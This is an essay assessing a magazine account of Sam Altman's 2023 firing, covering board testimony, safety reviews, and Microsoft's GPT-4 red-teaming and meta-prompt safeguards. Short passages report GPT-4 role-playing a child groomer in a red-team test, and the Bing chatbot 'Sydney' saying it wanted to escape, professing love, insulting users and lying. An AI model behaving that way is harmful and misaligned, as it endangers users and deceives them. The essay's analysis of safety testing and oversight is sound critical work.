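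Toner also gave reasons beyond the dispute over her paper. She said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety. For years, she said, he had been able to offer an "innocuous-sounding explanation" whenever the directors raised a concern, according to Fortune (2024). In October 2023, two executives told the board about their own experiences with him. Toner recalled, according to Business Insider, that they used the phrase "psychological abuse", thought he was the wrong person to lead the company to artificial general intelligence, and had "no belief that he could or would change".

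Her most memorable example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. She said OpenAI had not told the directors in advance and they learned of it on Twitter. She repeated this in the video deposition that jurors watched in May 2026. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that she had seen screenshots of the chatbot on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". She took the lack of notice as a sign that Altman had little interest in helping the directors oversee the company.

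Shivon Zilis, who was also a director when OpenAI released ChatGPT, remembered a stronger reaction. She testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication", and that this was the first worry about Altman she had raised internally. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* notes that she works for Neuralink, a company owned by Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, and that she is the mother of four of his children. Still, she and Toner agree that the board was not told about the launch beforehand, and Zilis took no part in the firing, so she had no decision of her own to defend.

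Duhigg's article doesn't mention that Altman told the board nothing about ChatGPT, the product that made OpenAI famous. In some ways this illustrates the board's statement better than the Toner affair, which the article does cover and in which Altman supposedly told directors false things about each other. Withholding information is much closer to the ordinary meaning of a lack of candour.

At the trial, Toner said there was "no one single cause" for the firing. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her describing a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She said it started when Sutskever confided his own concerns. The Verge (2026) reports her testimony that his and Murati's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. Her testimony counts against at least the simplest form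 of Gwern's reading, because Toner had more reason than anybody to treat the attempt to remove her as the main cause.

McCauley, who barely appears in Duhigg's article, also testified under oath by video. She had joined the board in November 2018, "cautiously optimistic" about a structure that was meant to resist pressure from investors but depended on the company's leaders to keep the board informed. According to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, she said the directors had "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and the worries that senior leaders had brought to them. She spoke of "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behaviour and of a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. Her testimony is close to the argument about accountability that an unnamed source had made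 to Duhigg.

### Sutskever's memos

Sutskever made the fullest written case against Altman. He said in his deposition that he had discussed Altman with Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, and that one of them, most likely D'Angelo, had asked whether he had screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo and, on its first page, accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs", and setting them against one another. When asked what he had thought the board should do about Altman, he answered "Termination." He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

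Sutskever sent the memo only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared it would leak. He said he kept it from Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make" the discussions "disappear". This supports Duhigg's explanation of the secrecy, and it comes from a director who later signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

The memo also changes Murati's part in the story. Duhigg presents her as a reluctant interim chief executive who soon turned against the directors, but Sutskever testified that most or all of his screenshots had come from her. The directors misjudged her when they took her promise of silence as support, but they had better grounds than a reader of the article would think. Duhigg had interviewed Murati that summer for a portrait of the partnership in which she is one of the heroes, and he either didn't know about her role or could not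 report it.

Murati's role also weakens the memo as evidence. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman once led, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, and he never checked it with Lightcap. OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about several such cases. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but when she asked whether he had since found out anything that changed his view, he said no. If much of what worried Sutskever and the directors reached them through Murati, their agreement about Altman is weaker evidence than the agreement of four independent witnesses would be. This doubt applies less to Toner's and McCauley's complaints about oversight, which came from their own dealings with Altman.

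### The 2026 investigation and Altman's answers

Farrow and Marantz had read the full memos, along with notes that Dario Amodei had kept about Altman, when they published their investigation in April 2026. They describe about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents, some photographed with a mobile phone, apparently to avoid detection on company devices. Semafor quotes their description of the papers as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". They found no single piece of conclusive evidence, and many of the incidents were small. For example, Altman supposedly offered two people the same job, or told contradictory stories about who would appear in a live stream. That may be another reason why the directors gave no examples in November 2023, since any one of them would have sounded too trivial to justify the firing.

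The board was alarmed to learn later that when Altman became chief executive, he had privately agreed to resign if Brockman and Sutskever both thought it necessary, in effect appointing "his own shadow board". All three men confirmed that the agreement existed. Brockman called it informal and "purely altruistic", and Altman objected to calling it a deal in exchange for the job.

The investigation also gives some support to Altman's complaint in Duhigg's article that the directors were out of their depth. Sue Yoon, a former board member, called the board "J.V. people", meaning junior varsity. She thought Altman could convince himself of whatever he was pitching, and was not a "Machiavellian villain". If Yoon is right, Altman could have misled the directors often without believing he was lying.

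Testifying in May 2026, Altman rejected the accusations as a whole. Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as people who had testified that Altman lied or misled them. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, and he attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. His answer doesn't address whether he should have told the board about ChatGPT, or what he told each director about Toner.

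When Musk's lawyer raised the phrase "consistently candid", Altman said "I do have doubts that was the full reason" and added that the directors had asked him to come back the next morning (Daily Journal, *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony*, 2026). Duhigg doesn't mention this request in his account of that Saturday. The jury didn't have to decide whether to believe Altman or his accusers, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

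Altman has come closest to discussing the pattern in his interviews with Farrow and Marantz. They report that when the directors pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception in a tense call after the firing, he told them, "I can't change my personality." A board member at the time took the remark as an admission that he lied to people and would not stop. Altman told the reporters that he didn't recall saying this and might have meant that he tries to be "a unifying force". He attributed the criticism to having been "too much of a conflict avoider", especially early in his career.

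## Was the dispute about safety?

Duhigg says the dispute was not about safety, and he seems to be right that the directors did not fire Altman for releasing AI too fast. But several of Altman's statements that they thought untrue were about safety reviews of OpenAI's models. OpenAI shared those reviews with Microsoft, and Microsoft had gone ahead without one at least once, which fits poorly with the article's account of how carefully the two companies worked together.

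### How Microsoft prepared GPT-4

Most of the article's evidence of care concerns Microsoft's work on GPT-4 before putting it into products. Microsoft had created a Responsible AI division in 2019, and eventually nearly 350 programmers, lawyers and policy experts worked on responsible AI in that division and other units. The division was among the first groups at the company to get a copy of GPT-4, and it had red teams test it. Red teams are groups of experts who try to make a system misbehave so that engineers can fix faults before the public finds them.

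In one test, a red-team member told GPT-4 to play a sexual predator grooming a twelve-year-old and act out their conversation. It did this so well that Sarah Bird, the head of responsible AI engineering, ordered new safeguards. A blanket refusal would have been simple to build, but it would also have turned away a parent asking how to teach a twelve-year-old about condoms, so the engineers needed GPT-4 to treat very similar questions differently.

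For this they used reinforcement learning with human feedback, which OpenAI had pioneered. Hundreds of workers around the world asked the model questions, including slightly improper ones. The model produced two answers to each question, the worker picked the better one, and the training shifted the model towards the kind of answer workers preferred. After hundreds of thousands of choices, its answers about birth control and children had become cautious and stressed theory over practice. Duhigg calls the results "rules", but the word is loose, because nobody writes them down and engineers mostly have to test the model again to find out what it has learned.

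Training could not cover every odd or devious question, so Microsoft also added hidden instructions in plain English, called meta-prompts, to everything a user typed. Some were specific, such as "If a user asks about explicit sexual activity, stop responding", and others just asked for politeness. Engineers could change a meta-prompt without retraining the model. The set varied with the request and sometimes included hundreds of instructions. But the model still had to interpret them, and Duhigg compares them to laws, which people also write in ordinary language and courts have to interpret whenever a case is slightly new.

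Finally, Microsoft ran copies of GPT-4 on hundreds of computers and had them talk to one another, for millions of exchanges each, with instructions to get the others to say something improper. Whenever one succeeded, engineers adjusted the meta-prompts and other safeguards and started again. This method must find many more lapses than human testers could, though it is presumably worst at finding those caused by tricks that GPT-4 would not produce itself.

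Microsoft (2023) described several of the same methods in a paper for the UK AI Safety Summit, held a few weeks before the firing. The paper also describes the joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI had set up in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release. Staff wrote up how they had tested a model and reduced its risks, and the board examined the results. Microsoft then ran a separate review of each product. Duhigg never mentions the board, although it was the nearest thing the companies had to the shared "protocol" in his subtitle.

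### Experimenting in public

Scott thought that testing inside a company had limits. "You have to experiment in public," he told Duhigg. His example was Dall-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which often produced pictures of empty shop shelves when testers asked for images related to Covid-19. Some Microsoft employees worried that the pictures would feed fears of economic collapse and wanted to change the safeguards. Others thought this was a silly use of engineers' time. Scott and Bird settled the argument by releasing a version to a limited group of the public. They watched social media, collected comments from users, and concluded that the pictures didn't bother anyone.

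Working this way has real advantages. Engineers are bad at guessing which faults will matter, and they can waste months on problems no user has. Users also learn from the product. Friedman said that programmers who used GitHub Copilot for a while developed an intuition for what it did well and badly, and a warning label would hardly have taught them as much.

But the empty shelves were an easy case, because Microsoft could have changed the safeguards if the pictures had upset people, and little would have been lost. Correcting a chatbot after it has helped a predator groom a child does nothing for that child. People harmed by someone else's use of a model may also never report it. Microsoft evidently understood this, since it looked for the grooming problem in private. So Scott's principle only works if somebody reviews a product before release and decides which harms are mild enough to try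 out on the public.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) takes the opposite view to Scott's. It urges Microsoft and OpenAI to do more of their testing in the laboratory, and says that ideally companies would withdraw products whose risks they can't thoroughly reduce. That would be safer, but it wouldn't answer Scott's question about the shelves. Duhigg concedes near the end that a gradual release might hide the dangers until it is too late, but he doesn't develop the point.

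### The Bing launch

In February 2023, Microsoft released a new version of its search engine Bing with a chatbot, the first Microsoft-branded product to use GPT-4. Duhigg reports that downloads jumped eightfold and that Nadella joked about beating the "800-pound gorilla", Google. He leaves out the chatbot's later conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, in which it said that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, and that it loved him and he was not happily married. The exchange made the newspaper's front page, and Microsoft and OpenAI "raced to reassure the public" (Fortune, 2023). Other users found that the chatbot could insult them, sulk and lie.

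Microsoft soon limited conversations to five turns, because the trouble came after long exchanges. The company had already had warnings, so this was not clearly a success for experimenting in public, even though a limited group of users found a fault and Microsoft fixed it. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports that Microsoft had tested the chatbot publicly in India in November 2022 and that users there had complained of similar behaviour. According to Techyes, the Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had also urged Microsoft to go slowly, because reducing the strange answers might take time.

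Duhigg describes Clippy, the hated paper-clip assistant of 1996, and Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down in 2016 after it praised Hitler on Twitter. He says the designers of the Office Copilots learned from these failures not to make AI seem human. He leaves out that nine months before his article appeared, a Microsoft chatbot had declared its love for a journalist, and the omission makes Microsoft's progress look better than it should.

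Some of the damage may also be permanent. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI #12* that records of Sydney's behaviour entered the text used to train later models, and he thinks this could plausibly affect all future AIs. Microsoft can't undo this, though it's hard to say how much harm it does, if any.

### The case that safety was not in dispute

When Duhigg talked to The New Yorker about the article, he said, "There was no debate over an issue such as safety". People were saying that OpenAI's staff thought Altman was moving too fast and taking too many risks, which Duhigg called "not really right at all".

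The article supports him by citing Brad Lightcap's memo to OpenAI's staff, which ruled out safety as a reason for the firing. The memo is useful evidence because Lightcap wrote it only a day after the firing. But he was not a director, so he was passing on what he had learned, and he was writing to frightened employees who needed reassurance that the company's products and finances were sound.

The WilmerHale review is more substantial. A special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm on 8 December 2023, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. They examined "the events concerning the November 17, 2023 removal" of Altman and Brockman from the board, and Altman's dismissal as chief executive. They also looked at management and governance issues raised with the old directors,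 and at others they found themselves.

WilmerHale found that the firing came from "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust", not from "concerns regarding product safety or security, the pace of development", OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers and partners. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, told reporters that it was "simply a breakdown in trust", according to OODA Loop (2024). Nadella also later testified that he hadn't thought safety was the problem.

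The summary is more favourable to the old directors than these quotations suggest. WilmerHale concluded that their statement about Altman's candour accurately gave their reasons, and that they had the right to fire him. It also found that they had rushed the decision, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". That last finding doesn't clear Altman of misleading anybody, because a board can have the right to fire someone without being obliged to.

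OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review also leaves open what destroyed the directors' trust in Altman. If a director stopped believing him because he had misdescribed a safety review, a lawyer could reasonably call that a loss of trust and still say the director had no complaint about the product. WilmerHale may have considered such cases, but outsiders can't check, because OpenAI published only the summary. Zvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes a passage in which many current and former employees told Farrow and Marantz they were shocked by how little OpenAI disclosed. Altman said he believed all directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings on the findings. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors said the continuing doubts might lead to another investigation.

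### What Altman said about safety reviews

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a book about OpenAI, as summarized in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

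Altman has answered accusations of this kind in general terms. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used testimony from Toner, Murati and Sutskever to attack Altman's credibility. Altman disagreed with his accusers and blamed miscommunication for the firing. Miscommunication is possible here, since someone who expects an approval can easily speak as if he already had it. But a director who caught the mistake would have good reason to ask for documents next time.

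The Indian test of Bing is more serious, and Microsoft is at least as much to blame as Altman. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, described the test in a June 2024 New York Times report, which the NZ Herald reprinted. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had heard that Microsoft did not have the Deployment Safety Board's approval. In his experience, the companies' safety procedures rarely slowed anything down.

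Microsoft denied the claim. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* said that readers hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would probably be disappointed, and noted that Kokotajlo's one specific complaint was about something Microsoft said had not happened. But according to the Indian news site Madhyamam, Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw first said that the tests did not involve GPT-4, and the company later confirmed that they did. In February 2023, Microsoft had told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". Perhaps Microsoft added GPT-4 to a test that was already running. That would help explain the confusion, but not the missing approval.

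OpenAI's directors learned of the incident in India by accident, when an employee took Tasha McCauley aside as she was leaving a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Altman had just spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it, Farrow and Marantz write. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told them the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

The best defence of Altman is that Microsoft was responsible for the test. Madhyamam reports that OpenAI had advised against it and that OpenAI's leaders did not hear about it at the time. Zvi writes that Altman "allowed" the test, which goes beyond Madhyamam's report. The charge of dishonesty depends on whether Altman knew about the test by the time he briefed the directors. Farrow and Marantz imply that he did when they write that he "neglected to mention" it, but they don't prove it.

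Describing the last episode under oath in May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when lawyers asked whether he had been telling the truth. She had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, whose account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). Hagey had earlier identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

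Murati now runs a rival AI company, and Altman's general denial covers her testimony. He may also have been busy and misremembered what the lawyer told him. But she was careful to check his surprising claim with the lawyer, and she repeated what she learned in a deposition, where lying would have been a crime.

### Speed or honesty?

At least some of the directors had heard about each of these incidents before they fired Altman. Toner had found out about the approvals herself, McCauley had heard about India from an employee, and Sutskever had included the GPT-4 Turbo story among the examples he collected for his memos. These incidents could therefore have influenced their decision, unlike some of what came out at the trial.

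In these episodes, the directors were not asking OpenAI to delay a model or arguing that a launch was too dangerous, as one would expect if they had been fighting over speed. Toner discovered that Altman had wrongly reported two approvals, and she could have objected to that even if she thought the features harmless. Zvi, who believes Altman deserved to be fired, says that releasing GPT-4 Turbo without the joint review was "not crazy", but he finds lying about the lawyers' opinion unacceptable. He says the story that safety campaigners brought Altman down is false and was spread largely by Altman's allies.

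The evidence suggests the dispute was about honesty rather than speed. But honesty about safety reviews is a safety matter for a board like OpenAI's, because the directors could not test GPT-4 themselves. They relied on reports that other people had tested it, and if Altman's reports were wrong, the reviews gave them no protection. Sutskever wrote in his memos that such behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI".

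Duhigg comes close to saying the same. He writes that the unhappy directors felt obliged to be "vigilant about A.I. becoming too dangerous" and believed they could not be with Altman in charge.

Duhigg's claim in the question-and-answer piece that nobody was debating safety is too broad for OpenAI as a whole. In 2023 the company promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new "superalignment" team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, which was meant to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that it got between 1% and 2%. The researchers believed the company was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him the promise had never been realistic. Scott's theory was that Sutskever's researchers resented losing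 computing power to the products. Some of those researchers were working on safety, so the resentment may have been partly about safety, but it isn't clear that the shortage influenced the vote to fire Altman.

### What the Indian test means for the "protocol"

Duhigg blames OpenAI's board for upsetting a careful system that Microsoft and OpenAI had built together. But in the Indian test a year earlier, Microsoft had ignored an important part of that system, against OpenAI's advice. The test also fits badly with Scott's belief that companies should be as transparent as possible about AI, since the people using Bing in India did not know they were trying out GPT-4.

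The safeguards in the article were probably real. Microsoft was more careful with the Office Copilots, perhaps because of what happened with Bing. It offered them first to a few large companies, and then to more users as it learned from the early ones. But a joint review can't do much if one partner can release a model without it and the other partner's directors learn of the release from an employee after a meeting. Microsoft said in its paper for the British summit that it had used the review for GPT-4. That may well be true of the official release, but the paper's description of the Deployment Safety Board doesn't mention India.

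Duhigg can hardly be blamed for missing the lack of approval, which became public six months after his article. Missing the Sydney story is harder to excuse, because it had been on the front page of The New York Times. If he had asked why a chatbot with so many safeguards behaved that way, he might have learned about the complaints from India, and perhaps about the review Microsoft had skipped.
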